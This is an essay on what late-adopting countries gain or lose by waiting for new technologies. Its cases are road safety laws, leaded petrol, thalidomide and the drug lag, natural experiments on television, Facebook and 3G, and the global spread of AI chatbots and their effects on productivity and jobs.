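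One likely reason is that seat-belt laws and air bags protect only people in cars. More than half of the people who die on the world's roads are motorcycle riders, pedestrians and cyclists, according to WHO's *Global experts strengthen vehicle safety regulations, apply new road safety technologies* (2026). Nine in ten road deaths occur in low- and middle-income countries. That share exaggerates the difference in risk, because most of the world's people live there, but Kopits and Cropper also projected that the 2020 death rate in developing countries would be more than twice the rate in rich ones. Seat-belt mandates and air bags are also still less common in poorer countries, according to Stobbe's *Rich countries have cut road deaths by more than 30%* (2026).

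Australia also had an early helmet law for motorcyclists that other countries could copy. *Road manslaughter*, a 2009 article, complains that Vietnam took 36 years to learn from Australia's belt and helmet laws of 1970 and 1971. When Vietnam finally made helmets compulsory in December 2007, 95 percent of riders complied almost immediately, and the law saved an estimated 1,000 lives in 2008. Vietnam had few motor vehicles for much of those 36 years, so not all of the delay led to deaths. But riders complied so quickly that it is hard to argue the country needed decades to prepare.

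For its review *Road safety*, the research organisation Rethink Priorities asked experts how such laws spread. They thought that governments learn from one another, for example through ASEAN, the association of South-East Asian states. Some added that most of the copying happens when charities and campaign groups deliberately take a successful campaign from one country to the next. If they are right, a government can know about another country's example for years before anyone makes it act.

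### Leaded petrol

In 1921 researchers at General Motors discovered that tetraethyl lead made petrol engines run better (Michigan Public, 2021). Petrol companies were using it by 1922. In 1924 workers at a Standard Oil refinery in the United States died after suffering convulsions. AFP's *World eliminates leaded petrol in ‘huge milestone’ for health, environment* (2021) mentions that staff called the place the "looney gas building". The deaths showed that the concentrated additive was poisonous, but scientists took decades to establish that the much smaller amounts in exhaust fumes also harmed people in the street.

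By the 1970s almost all the petrol in the world contained lead, even in countries with few cars. A new additive can spread much faster than the car, because drivers can keep using the cars they have. Most followers therefore had no geographic buffer before leaded petrol arrived, but they did have time before heavy use, since a country with few cars burns little petrol.

Japan and the United States began removing lead from petrol in the 1970s. Japan finished in the 1980s, and the United States banned leaded petrol for ordinary road vehicles from 1996. China and India had stopped using it by 2002. Kopits and Cropper count 34 motor vehicles per 1,000 people in India in 1999, and 779 in the United States. India therefore gave up leaded petrol only a few years after the United States, but when it had far fewer vehicles per person. It avoided the lead exposure that decades of growing traffic on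 leaded fuel would have brought.

Most poorer countries were much slower. In 2002, 117 countries were still using leaded petrol, according to *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021), a press release from the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP). That year UNEP and its partners began a campaign to end leaded petrol, and sub-Saharan Africa was free of it by 2006. Most of the Asia-Pacific region followed by 2007, according to *UNEP partnership announces end of lead use in gasoline*, in the trade magazine Fuels & Lubes. North Korea, Myanmar and Afghanistan had stopped by 2016. Algeria was last, and its filling stations ran out of leaded petrol in July 2021, almost a century after the fuel first went on sale.

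### Why the followers kept using it

Some countries were slow to act on the warnings partly because nobody could see the harm. Studies suggest that lead from petrol lowered children's intelligence scores by 5 to 10 points, but a parent can't know what a child's score would otherwise have been. Lead also contributes to heart disease and strokes, but both have many other causes. Ghana's environment minister, quoted by UNEP, said the country became more determined to remove lead after public blood tests found high levels in its own people. Those results were harder to dismiss than evidence from abroad, such as Lancashire's experience, which Japanese mill owners could say didn't apply to Japan.

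Replacing lead also costs money, because some refineries need new equipment to make good petrol without it. UNEP's campaign, which supported 86 countries, included technical advice and investment in refinery upgrades. State ownership can make the switch harder. In Algeria, the national oil company, Sonatrach, sold leaded petrol, so the government had to act against its own company's established business.

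Some companies had an interest in keeping the old fuel on sale, since a longer gap between the first ban and the last meant extra years of sales. UNEP reports that its campaign had to overcome resistance from local oil dealers and lead producers. The producers lost customers with each ban in a rich country, and countries without a ban became a larger share of the remaining market. A country that follows can therefore become a market for what the leading countries have banned.

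UNEP notes that Europe, the United States and Japan also export millions of poor-quality used vehicles to low- and middle-income countries, where they add to air pollution and are likely to cause accidents. A rich country that tightens its standards can make its own roads safer and still sell its older cars abroad. The buyers get cheap transport, which may well be worth more to them than a newer car they can't afford. But the average car on their roads is then older, and less safe than current technology would allow.

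UNEP doesn't estimate how much of the delay was due to the companies, the cost of refineries or a lack of interest. Sub-Saharan Africa finished its phase-out within four years of the campaign's start, which suggests that none of these obstacles was insurmountable. Yet the case against lead had been strong enough for Japan and the United States to act some thirty years earlier.

### What the delay bought

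Countries that motorised late got better cars and tested rules, and many of them cut their death rates faster than the first countries to motorise had. But death rates in the late-motorising countries peaked no lower. Starting late also meant that people with lower incomes could buy vehicles, so traffic could grow faster than a ministry could build safe crossings or train police.

For lead, the delay may have caused more deaths than it prevented, except in countries such as India that acted while they still had few vehicles. UNEP estimates that ending leaded petrol prevents more than 1.2 million premature deaths a year, about as many as road crashes cause worldwide. Any such estimate is rough, because death certificates don't list leaded petrol as a cause. But if it is even half right, follower countries made their worst use of decades of warning on a harm comparable in size to road crashes.

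Waiting longer would probably not have helped. The leading countries' evidence on lead was already decades old when UNEP began its campaign. The campaign added money for refineries, technical help and blood tests done in the countries still using leaded petrol, all of which could have come in the 1980s.

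## Thalidomide: a delay made by a regulator, and what delays cost

Thalidomide, a sleeping pill from the late 1950s, comes unusually close to an experiment on delay. Companies sold the same pill in dozens of countries while the United States kept it off the market. The effect of delay is harder to isolate with cars, because countries that got them late also had different roads, different vehicles and much less money than the early ones. Part of the American delay was also deliberate, whereas poor countries mostly got cars late because they couldn't afford them. A drug is not a general-purpose technology, however, since most of an economy has no use for it.

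### How the United States came to wait

The West German company Chemie Grünenthal launched thalidomide in 1957 as an over-the-counter pill for sleeplessness and morning sickness. Companies eventually marketed it in 46 countries and advertised it as completely safe, according to the medical review *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis*. It had already harmed at least one child before the launch. Scientific American's *Was Thalidomide Safe?* tells of a Grünenthal employee who took samples home to his pregnant wife, and whose daughter was born without ears on Christmas Day 1956. Almost five years passed before the German doctor Widukind Lenz connected thalidomide with birth defects.

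The American company Merrell applied to sell thalidomide in September 1960. A 1938 law required the company to give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence that the drug was safe, and allowed it to start selling after sixty days unless the FDA objected. The application went to Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist who had joined the FDA the month before. Kelsey recalls in *Autobiographical Reflections* that her supervisors expected no problems with a sleeping pill and thought the application suitable for a beginner.

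All three reviewers found faults. The chemist, who read German, found mistakes in Merrell's translations. The pharmacologist noted that animals absorbed the drug poorly, so their survival of large doses was weak evidence of its safety. Kelsey thought many of the thirty or so doctors' reports were more like testimonials than studies. None of these objections depended on what had happened to patients in Europe. Merrell sent more material, and the FDA again found it incomplete.

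Early in 1961 Kelsey read a letter in the British Medical Journal from a doctor whose patients had developed painful nerve damage after taking thalidomide for a long time. She reasoned that if a few months of the drug could injure an adult's nerves, up to nine months of it might injure a fetus. Merrell's only study of pregnant women covered late pregnancy. According to *Helen B. Taussig (1898-1986)*, thalidomide stops the limbs from forming when the mother takes it between about the 35th and 49th day, so Merrell's study could not have detected the danger. The company was in a hurry, because sedatives sold best at Christmas, and it offered to add a pregnancy warning to the label, but it never quite satisfied the FDA about the nerve damage.

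On 30 November 1961 Merrell telephoned to say that Grünenthal was withdrawing the drug. Kelsey admits that she was very surprised, since her worry about pregnancy had been largely theoretical. News from abroad had reached the FDA late and partly by luck:

| Evidence | What people abroad knew | How it reached the FDA |
|---|---|---|
| Nerve damage | Probably on European labels by September 1960; in a British journal on 31 December | Kelsey read the journal about a month later, after a postal delay |
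| More babies with malformed limbs | German doctors noticed the rise before they knew the cause | The FDA did not know until November 1961 |
| Thalidomide as the cause | Lenz made the connection in November 1961 | A telephone call from Merrell on 30 November |
| Photographs and case histories | Helen Taussig, an American heart specialist, collected them in Germany in early 1962 | Taussig showed them to Kelsey on 6 April |

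### The harm that got through

Thalidomide harmed about 5,000 children in West Germany and at least 10,000 worldwide, according to *The Duogynon controversy and ignorance production in post-thalidomide West Germany*, a history of a later drug dispute. The FDA traced about 17 cases in the United States. The United States had more than three times West Germany's population, so the same rate of harm would have meant around 16,000 cases there.

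Some American babies were also born malformed, because the 1938 law hardly regulated drugs still being tested. Seidman reports in *The Politics of Policy Analysis* (1977) that Merrell had distributed more than 2.5 million tablets to about 1,200 doctors as experimental supplies. Around 20,000 patients took them, including 624 reported as pregnant. Doctors had no legal duty to tell patients that the drug was experimental. Ten of the malformed babies were born to women who had taken these tablets, and the other mothers had obtained the drug overseas. None of these figures includes miscarriages and stillbirths, which nobody could count.

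The FDA didn't know how widely Merrell had distributed the drug. It had asked for the names of doctors whose patients had taken thalidomide for months, and Merrell supplied thirty or forty. Merrell's first warning, in December 1961, went only to a limited group of doctors. The FDA didn't get the full list until late April 1962, almost five months after the German withdrawal, and Kelsey says the recall wasn't complete until July.

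Comparison with the United States could also have helped Germany find the cause sooner. A German researcher, H. Weicker, wrote to American medical centres asking whether they too were seeing more babies with malformed limbs. Only Cincinnati, Merrell's home city, reported any. That should have pointed to thalidomide, but Weicker believed that Merrell was already selling the drug across the United States, so he ruled it out. Kelsey writes that a letter from the German manufacturer gave that false impression.

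### Why a short delay was enough

Thalidomide had been on sale in West Germany for about four years before Lenz identified the harm. Merrell's late application kept the drug off the American market for three of those years, and the FDA's objections kept it off for most of the fourth. If the FDA had let the first sixty days run out, American sales could have begun in November 1960, about a year before the German withdrawal. The FDA didn't have to wait for a new law because it already had the power to refuse the application.

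To delay approval, the FDA only had to find Merrell's evidence of safety inadequate. Governments that wanted to remove lead from petrol, by contrast, had to make a case against a product already on sale while people kept breathing the fumes. Kelsey notes that withdrawing an approved drug was tedious, which was one reason to settle every doubt before approval.

The harm was unusually easy to recognise. Missing arms are rare and visible at birth, and they were seen less than nine months after the mother took the pill. If thalidomide had instead lowered children's intelligence by a few points, as lead does, another year of waiting would probably have revealed nothing. The harm was also limited to people who took the drug and their children, so its use in Germany did not endanger children in the United States, except when travellers brought tablets home.

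Other countries could have given their regulators the same power. Britain could watch the American system from 1938, but it introduced safety reviews before sale only in 1963, after British children had been harmed. Until then, it checked the safety of drugs mainly after they were on the market, according to Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (1978).

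### The case against waiting

In 1962 Congress made the American rules much stricter. Companies now had to show that a drug was effective as well as safe, and to submit their plans to the FDA before testing it on people. The FDA gained control over advertising claims, and drugs were no longer approved automatically after sixty days. Wardell and Lasagna, in *Regulation and Drug Development* (1975), argue that these requirements would not have prevented a disaster like thalidomide. That seems too strong for the American cases, because more than half of them came from the loosely supervised trials that the new law brought under control.

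The economist Sam Peltzman (1973) estimated how much the 1962 law reduced the number of new drugs. American companies had introduced 233 drugs with new active ingredients in 1957–61, but only 93 in the next five years and 76 in the five after that. Peltzman used the relationship between demand for medicines and the number of new drugs from 1948 to 1962 to predict how many there would have been without the law. He attributed the whole difference between the predicted and actual numbers to the law.

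To judge whether the law had at least protected people from useless drugs, Peltzman checked whether demand for a new drug fell as doctors gained experience with it, as it should have if exaggerated claims had misled them. Demand four years after launch was much the same as at the start, both before and after 1962. In Seidman's summary, consumers gained about $100 million a year by buying fewer ineffective drugs, but lost $300–400 million from having fewer new drugs and less information, and another $50 million from weaker competition. On safety, Peltzman thought the law had so far neither prevented much harm nor delayed any extraordinary advance. He still suggested that Americans would be better off accepting a higher risk of another thalidomide in return for faster progress.

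The pharmacologist William Wardell found in *Introduction of new therapeutic drugs in the United States and Great Britain* (1973) that between 1962 and 1971 nearly four times as many new drugs became available only in Britain as only in the United States. This gap became known as the drug lag. Wardell then asked British specialists how their patients would do without particular drugs. They estimated that without carbenoxolone, a treatment for stomach ulcers, more than half of the patients taking it would heal more slowly and a fifth would not heal at all. These estimates were the opinions of doctors who already used the drugs, so they may have overstated the benefits.

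Wardell also surveyed doctors in Rochester, New York, who on average had heard of only 1.6 of the 12 drugs on his list. Six of 45 relevant specialists knew of salbutamol, an asthma drug. Most of these doctors weren't following what British doctors prescribed, even though waiting was supposed to let Americans learn from Britain.

Wardell and Lasagna also looked for harm from drugs that Britain had accepted and the United States had not. They found that Britain had later withdrawn or restricted only a few of these drugs, and they judged the damage small. In a North American study of more than 6,000 hospital patients, only two of 27 deaths caused by treatment involved new or recent drugs. They concluded that the United States had lost more than it gained from its caution.

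Econlib reports Wardell's estimate that more than 3,700 Americans may have died from less safe drugs because nitrazepam, a sleeping pill, arrived five years later than in Britain. Merrell had made a similar argument for thalidomide in 1961, stressing that people could not kill themselves with it as they could with barbiturates, then the usual sleeping pills. Kelsey grants that there was some truth in this. A regulator with both applications could not have known from this argument alone which drug it was right to delay.

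### How strong is the case?

Grabowski and colleagues point out that Peltzman's estimate attributes the whole shortfall to the law, although other things also changed around 1962. Thalidomide had made doctors and companies more cautious, safety tests were becoming more elaborate, and researchers may already have made the easier discoveries. Another economist, Martin Baily, had tried to separate the law's effect from that of a shortage of discoveries left to make. His model implied that the law more than tripled the cost of developing a drug. But when Grabowski and colleagues added five more years of data, his measure of this shortage no longer had a statistically significant effect.

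New drugs also became rarer in Britain, which did not require formal proof that drugs worked until 1971. This suggests that the American law was not the only cause of the decline. But many of Britain's new drugs came from American laboratories, and a drop in these accounted for much of the British decline, so the American law could have reduced the supply of new drugs in both countries.

The FDA at first denied that there was a problem, telling a Senate subcommittee in 1973 that Americans were not missing any significant drug of proven safety and effectiveness. In 1974 the head of its drugs bureau retracted this and conceded that some drugs available only abroad offered modest gains in safety, effectiveness or convenience. Seidman says the agency had by then begun to speed up its approvals. It had approved no new heart and circulation drugs between 1968 and 1972, partly because of one sceptical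 official.

Later evidence on safety supports caution more than Wardell did. Abraham and Davis (2005), in *A comparative analysis of drug safety withdrawals*, found that Britain withdrew more than twice as many new drugs on safety grounds as the United States did between 1971 and 1992. Britain also allowed more drugs onto the market, so it would have had more withdrawals even with equally careful regulators. The heart drug practolol is an awkward example for the critics. Peltzman cited it to the Senate in 1973 as a drug Americans lacked, but Abraham and Davis (2006), in *Testing times*, describe it as the first British drug disaster after thalidomide.

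A full comparison would need the number of people helped as well as the number harmed, but Wardell and Lasagna observe that researchers could estimate a drug's total harm and had no way to estimate its total benefit. Harm also drew more political attention than lost benefit, which gave the FDA good reason to wait too long. A child injured by a drug can appear before a committee, but nobody can identify the patients who would have survived if a drug had come sooner. Alexander Schmidt, who then ran the FDA, said he could not find a single congressional hearing into a failure to approve a drug.

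The harm from waiting also depends on what the product is for. Waiting an extra year for one more sleeping pill does most people little harm, but during an epidemic a delay of even a few months can do a great deal. *Peltzman Revisited*, a recent economic study, finds that the accelerated approval of vaccines in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits.

### When the United States goes first

The American lag lasted well into the 1980s. Kaitin, Mattison and colleagues (1989), in *The drug lag*, found 70 new drugs available only in Britain in 1977–87, and 54 available only in the United States. Britain got new respiratory drugs about five years earlier than the United States.

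A 1992 law introduced fees from drug companies and deadlines for the FDA's reviews, which then became much faster. According to figures cited in *Eliminating the U.S. drug lag* (Olson, 2013), the number of drugs launched first in the United States rose from 44 in 1982–92 to 156 in 1993–2003, while the number launched first in the European Union fell from 260 to 151. Other countries could now learn from American patients' experience with new drugs. Whether they should wait for those results depends on a trade-off that economists have studied in formal models.

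Olson tested whether experience abroad had made drugs safer for Americans, using reports of bad reactions to drugs that the FDA approved between 1990 and 2004. The longer a drug had been used abroad before its American launch, the fewer problems it caused after approval. This is direct evidence that a delay can protect later users. Wide use can reveal rare side effects, or effects on children and old people, that trials often miss.

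But drugs launched first in the United States had fewer serious reactions than drugs launched first abroad, so being first put American patients at less risk than one might expect. Companies may have brought their strongest applications to the FDA first. Olson also checked whether they were launching safer imitations of existing drugs there, but the pattern held for novel drugs too.

Countries can also learn from one another after a drug is on sale in all of them, if somebody keeps good records. The FDA's warnings in 1966 and 1969 that contraceptive pills could cause blood clots relied entirely on British and Scandinavian studies, according to Wardell and Lasagna. Britain made less use of foreign evidence in the 1960s, during an epidemic of asthma deaths that researchers linked to overuse of an inhaled drug. Australia had issued a warning three years earlier, and heeding it could have saved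 lives.

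## Television and Facebook: how gradual arrival let researchers measure effects

Most effects of a new technology are harder to identify than the missing limbs that thalidomide caused. Test scores, depression and trust in government rise and fall for many reasons, so a change after a technology arrives is weak evidence that the technology caused it. Economists who studied television, Facebook and mobile internet addressed this problem by comparing places that had the technology with places that did not have it yet.

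### How the comparison works

Suppose a new website opens to students at some colleges but not yet at others, and a survey measures depression before and after. The figures here are invented:

| Colleges | Depressed before | Depressed after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the website | 20% | 26% | +6 points |
| Still waiting | 15% | 19% | +4 points |

Depression rose by 6 percentage points at the colleges with the website. It also rose by 4 points at the colleges without it, perhaps because graduates were finding it harder to get jobs. If the colleges with the website would have had the same 4-point rise anyway, the website added 2 points:

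**effect = (26 − 20) − (19 − 15) = 2 percentage points**

Economists call this method difference in differences. It compares the change in depression in each group, which allows for one group having had more depression to begin with. It depends on the assumption, called parallel trends, that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the website.

That assumption is shakier when the groups start from different levels. At the waiting colleges, depression rose by 4 points from 15 percent, an increase of about 27 percent. If depression had risen by the same proportion at the other colleges without the website, it would have reached 25.3 percent there. The website's effect would then be 0.7 points, about a third of the first estimate. The survey can't show which assumption is right.

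The method fails if every college gets the website on the same day. The colleges that started at 15 percent then reach 21 percent, with 4 points from the general rise and 2 from the website. Depression rises by 6 points at every college, so the calculation gives an effect of zero. Researchers can't tell from these figures whether the website caused all of the rise, part of it or none.

### Television and test scores

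Television reached American cities at different times partly by accident. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses broadcasters, allowed full commercial television from July 1941, but the war soon stopped the building of stations. The FCC issued more than 100 licences between 1946 and 1948. It then stopped issuing them for almost four years because it had put stations in neighbouring areas too close together and their signals interfered. In 1950, more than a third of households owned a television in the areas that had received broadcasts longest, compared with no more than 1 percent in areas still without them.

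Gentzkow and Shapiro (2007), in *Preschool Television Viewing and Adolescent Test Scores*, used these gaps to test whether television harms young children's minds. They took the test scores of more than 300,000 pupils, aged roughly 11 to 17, from a national survey in 1965. In areas where broadcasts began in 1954, the oldest pupils had no television until they were about six, while the youngest had it from birth. Both age groups had always had television in areas where broadcasts began before 1948. If television did harm, younger pupils' scores relative to those of older pupils should have been lower in the areas that got television late than in the areas that got it early.

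Each extra year of television before school age raised later test scores by about 0.02 standard deviations, or 0.3 points on an IQ scale. The data rule out a harm of more than about half an IQ point per year of viewing. The results were most positive for children whose mothers had not finished high school or whose families spoke another language at home. Gentzkow and Shapiro conclude that the effect of television depends on what a child would otherwise be doing. For a child with few books and little conversation at home, television may be an improvement.

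One objection is that the areas that got television early differed from those that got it late. The early areas had five times as many people on average, and incomes 24 percent higher, because the FCC favoured large markets and broadcasters wanted rich ones. Gentzkow and Shapiro adjusted for both and found that the remaining differences in timing had no clear link to residents' education, age or race. The age of the evidence is a bigger problem for applying it today. It covers children under six watching the programmes of the 1950s, and does not cover violence or obesity.

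### Facebook and students' mental health

Facebook opened at Harvard in February 2004 and admitted other colleges one group at a time, until it opened to the public in September 2006. Students needed an email address from an admitted college, so those at waiting colleges could not join early. The company expanded gradually because it had few servers at first and wanted to seem exclusive.

Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022), in *Social Media and Mental Health*, collected the dates Facebook launched at 775 colleges, mostly from archived copies of its front page, which used to list the newest colleges. They matched these dates with more than 430,000 responses to a national survey of students' health from 2000 to 2008. After Facebook arrived at a college, an index of poor mental health rose by 0.085 standard deviations compared with colleges that didn't have it yet. They estimate this is equivalent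 to 2 more students in every 100 suffering from depression, on top of the 25 who already did, or to about a fifth of the effect of losing a job.

The survey didn't ask students whether they used Facebook, so the estimate covers everyone at a college, including students who never joined but whose friends did. This is useful because a social network can affect people who stay off it. The effect was larger for students who lived off campus or came from poorer families. Braghieri and colleagues think Facebook led students to compare their lives unfavourably with their classmates'.

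The main objection comes from Dean Eckles, a researcher who has worked for Facebook. Because of the survey's privacy rules, the economists knew only the semester in which each college got Facebook, which left them with four groups of colleges. Eckles (2023), in *thefacebook and mental health trends*, points out that the earliest group contained places like Harvard and Duke, while the last included many community colleges. Students in the earliest group already had worse mental health before Facebook existed, and the gap was about as large as the effect the study found. There is little reason to expect parallel trends in groups that started out so different.

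The estimate also loses statistical significance if either the earliest or the last group is left out, and without the earliest it falls to 0.059. Braghieri and colleagues replied that dropping the earliest group could bias the estimate downwards, since its students had used Facebook longest and the harm seemed to grow with use. They had also compared students at the same college who had been exposed for different lengths of time, which avoids comparing Harvard with a community college. Before Facebook arrived, the groups showed no sign of diverging. The study is still fairly good evidence that early Facebook did some harm, but the exact size of that harm is doubtful.

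Braghieri and colleagues could reliably estimate the harm from Facebook for only two semesters after a college got it. Even a perfect study would have faced a similar limit, because after that no colleges without Facebook were left for comparison. Gentzkow and Shapiro could look for television's effects more than a decade after children had first watched it, because the areas had waited years for television and children of different ages had lived through different parts of the wait.

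### Mobile internet and trust in government

The spread of 3G, the first mobile network fast enough for browsing and video, let economists use the same method across much of the world. *3G Internet and Confidence in Government* (Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya, 2019) combined maps of 3G coverage with Gallup surveys of 840,537 people in 116 countries between 2008 and 2017. The researchers divided the countries into 2,232 regions and checked whether opinions changed more in regions where coverage grew faster.

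Going from no 3G coverage to full coverage lowered the share of people who had confidence in their government by 6.3 percentage points. In the average region, 39 percent of the population gained coverage over the decade, so confidence fell by about 2.5 points, from an average of 51 percent. In European elections, governing parties lost votes as 3G spread, and populist parties gained them.

Governments and phone companies don't choose at random where to build networks, and a region that gets 3G may be changing in other ways. Guriev and colleagues therefore ran several checks. Older 2G networks, which carried calls and texts but hardly any internet, did not reduce confidence in government. Nor did 3G change people's confidence in the local police, whose work they can see for themselves. Lightning damages network equipment and slows construction, so the researchers also made estimates using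 only the differences in coverage due to lightning. These also showed a fall in confidence in government.

The estimated effects of 3G were smaller when the economists compared regions only with other regions of the same country in the same year, though they remained statistically significant on five of six measures. This comparison removes the influence of national scandals and recessions, which could otherwise look like an effect of 3G. Such events may have inflated the original estimates. Another possible reason, which Guriev and colleagues point to, is that 3G often reached every region of a country at the same time, so the method had no comparison group in those countries even years before ChatGPT.

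It is also unclear whether a government should count the fall in trust as a harm. Trust fell only where the internet was uncensored, and in the least corrupt countries, such as Denmark and Switzerland, it rose. This suggests that people were learning true things about their governments. But the economists had no data to test how much false stories also contributed, which a regulator would want to know before acting.

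### Evidence that came too late for the rollout

These studies came too late to influence how the technologies spread. The Facebook study appeared 16 years after the site opened to the public, and the television study appeared more than half a century after the FCC began issuing licences again. In 2001, before these studies appeared, the American Academy of Pediatrics advised parents to severely restrict young children's viewing.

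Some of the delay was avoidable. The health survey that Braghieri and colleagues used had collected all the responses they needed by 2008, and Facebook had published the launch dates. But faster research would have helped only a little. In September 2005, the first 100 colleges to get Facebook already had 86 users for every 100 undergraduates. A researcher who had started when the last colleges joined would have been studying a product most students already used.

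Evidence that arrives late can still affect later rules. The US Surgeon General cited the Facebook study in an advisory on young people and social media, and the study is also relevant to whether countries should set age limits for these sites. But by then the product had changed. The Facebook of 2004 had profiles and lists of friends but no feed of posts, and students had no general way to share photographs. The effects of today's feeds and videos could be better or worse than those the study measured.

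The political scientist Kevin Munger thinks this is a general weakness of research on online services. During the 2020 American election, independent academics and Facebook's owner, Meta, ran large experiments, including one that showed people posts in chronological order instead of recommended posts. In *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?*, Munger notes that Instagram's feed began to rely much more on recommendations in 2021, two years before the results came out. AI models change at least as fast. If ChatGPT had spread from college to college, a careful study of its first version might now be mainly of historical interest.

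This kind of evidence has usually come after a launch, so the loss of gradual arrival probably matters less for decisions about the launch than for governments trying to work out years later what a technology did and whether to restrict it.

### Drawing lots when everyone already has AI

Researchers studying AI can rarely compare places that have it with places that don't, apart from brief exceptions such as Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT. They can instead create a comparison group by random assignment. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, did this with experienced open-source programmers. The programmers listed the tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI.

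In the first experiment, in early 2025, tasks took 19 percent longer with AI. A second experiment began that August with newer tools and 57 programmers. METR (2026) reports that tasks took 18 percent less time with AI for the ten programmers who had also been in the first experiment, and 4 percent less for the new recruits. Neither result was statistically significant. The margin of error for the returning programmers ran from 38 percent less time to 9 percent more.

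METR considers even these figures unreliable, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30 and 50 percent said they had held back tasks they didn't want to risk doing without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made it harder to recruit people. The study was therefore most likely to miss the programmers and tasks that stood to gain most from AI, and METR believes the true gain in speed was probably larger than it measured.

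Students at colleges still waiting for Facebook in 2004 had no such choice, so they made a good comparison group. METR is considering shorter experiments with higher pay, which might bring back some of the missing programmers. But as people come to depend on AI, finding anyone willing to go without it will probably get more expensive.

Experiments on individuals, even good ones, are also weak evidence about a whole society. If one programmer finishes a job in half the time, she can go home early or take on more work. If every programmer does, software may become cheaper, and companies may hire fewer programmers or write far more software. Meta's election experiments had the same limitation. A person who gives up Facebook for a few weeks still lives among people who use it, and the academics acknowledged that their design could not measure the effects on society. Braghieri and colleagues came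 closer to measuring those effects because whole colleges joined Facebook at once.

### Comparing firms and occupations

A company can recreate a gradual rollout on a small scale by giving its staff access to AI in phases. If it gives an AI assistant to a randomly chosen half of its offices in January and to the rest in June, it has a comparison group for five months. But managers may want to start with their most eager teams, and people in the waiting offices may use AI on their own phones. Some of the company's gain may also come from taking customers from its rivals, who would then lose business.

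Comparing companies that adopt AI with companies that don't is easier, but adopters may already have been growing faster. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) calls this comparison promising but lists several problems with it. Adopters differ from other companies, data on who uses AI are often poor, and companies may change their hiring before they adopt it.

Researchers can also compare people or places that a change affects a lot with those it affects only slightly, which can work even when the change arrives everywhere at once. In December 2023 the e-scooter company Swing removed a riding mode without speed control in all 52 of its cities. *Do E-Scooter Speed Governance Policies Reduce Harsh Acceleration and Deceleration?* (2026) uses the fact that this mode had accounted for about 70 percent of trips in some cities and less than 1 percent in others. Removing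 the mode could hardly change how people rode in cities where hardly anyone had used it, so those cities can serve as a comparison group.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues make a similar comparison between occupations. They sort jobs into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could do, and follow between 3.5 and 5 million American workers through the records of ADP, a payroll company. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 in the two most exposed groups fell by about 11 percent. In the other three groups, it rose by about 10 percent. For every 100 young workers at the start, the exposed jobs now had 89 and the others 110:

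**89 ÷ 110 = 0.81, or 19 percent fewer than if exposed jobs had kept pace**

Older workers in the same occupations showed no comparable gap. Most of the difference came from companies hiring fewer young people, and it was concentrated in jobs where people mainly use AI to do tasks for them. Where people mainly use it to help with their own work, employment was flat or rising. *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation* (Ahn and Carollo, 2026) uses different American data and also finds that the chances of finding or switching jobs have fallen more for workers in highly exposed jobs.

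Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim AI caused the whole gap. Jobs with high and low exposure had already diverged at times before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic, so the assumption of parallel trends is doubtful here too. Exposed jobs also employ more graduates. In one version of the analysis, employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for the share of graduates reduced the fall to 9 points. Something else may have made companies hire fewer graduates, or AI may be affecting graduates because it can do the work they usually do at the start of their careers. The gap is also smaller in national surveys than in the payroll data.

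Demand for young office workers could have fallen for other reasons, which might produce some of this pattern. But those reasons are harder to square with the link to automation, or with a gap that kept widening long after interest rates peaked. AI probably explains part of the 19 percent, though nobody can yet say how much.

Even if AI explained the whole gap, the figure would not be the share of young people's jobs that AI had destroyed. A graduate who becomes an electrician because no one is hiring junior programmers widens the gap even though she has a job, because employment falls in one group and rises in the other. And if AI made the whole economy richer or poorer, employment could rise or fall equally in every occupation without changing the gap. Total employment in the payroll sample rose by about 6 percent over the period, but researchers have no similar country without AI for comparison,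 so they cannot tell whether it would otherwise have risen by 3 percent or by 9.

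## How evenly AI chatbots have spread across the world

Chatbots became available almost everywhere at once, so economists have no country without AI to use for comparison. But many people who could use a chatbot never do, and a company can work much as before even when most of its staff use one. A country that adopts AI later than others has little or no time to prepare for harms that come with access alone. It may have a few years before harms that depend on mass use, and perhaps longer before those that depend on how hospitals, banks and ministries use AI.

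### Access came with the internet

A chatbot runs in its maker's data centres, so the user needs only a phone or laptop and a connection. When ChatGPT launched, phone companies had already spent decades laying cables and putting up masts, and people already owned phones. OpenAI could open it to Kenya and Peru on the same day as California without building anything in either country. WIPO contrasts this with electric cars, which need charging stations, and with genetically modified crops, which have to suit the local soil, climate and pests. Those crops take an average of 16.5 years to go from discovery to regulatory approval.

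At launch, OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or Belarus, among other countries, although some people there hid their location to use it. Chinese companies released their own chatbots to the public in 2023. DeepSeek, another Chinese company, later released a free chatbot and an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. According to Microsoft's *Global AI adoption in 2025*, DeepSeek is most popular in China, Russia, Iran, Cuba and Belarus, and is gaining ground across Africa. In most of the countries OpenAI left out, the exclusion seems to have delayed chatbots by a couple of years at most.

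Far more people lack access because they are poor. Microsoft's *Understanding global AI diffusion* (2025) estimates that nearly four billion people lack the basics needed to take part in the AI economy. In the Global South, roughly the developing countries of Africa, Latin America and Asia, 65.7 percent of people use the internet, compared with 90.1 percent in the richer Global North. Fewer than half of people in the South have basic digital skills.

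Early users outside the English-speaking world also got a worse product. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) compares OpenAI's models on the same exam-style questions in English and Japanese. The March 2023 model answered 70 percent correctly in English and 50 percent in Japanese. By August 2024 a newer model had narrowed the gap to nine points, and a year later GPT-5 did slightly better in Japanese than in English on a harder test. People in Japan could use ChatGPT from the start, but they waited more than two and a half years for a version that worked as well in Japanese as in English.

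Microsoft thinks AI models' better language skills are one reason for the recent growth in Asia, which has 12 of the 15 economies where use has grown fastest since mid-2025. In South Korea, use rose by about five percentage points in the second half of 2025, after the release of GPT-5, which was much better in Korean. The timing is consistent with Microsoft's explanation, but South Korea's government was also promoting AI during those months, so the new model may not account for the whole increase.

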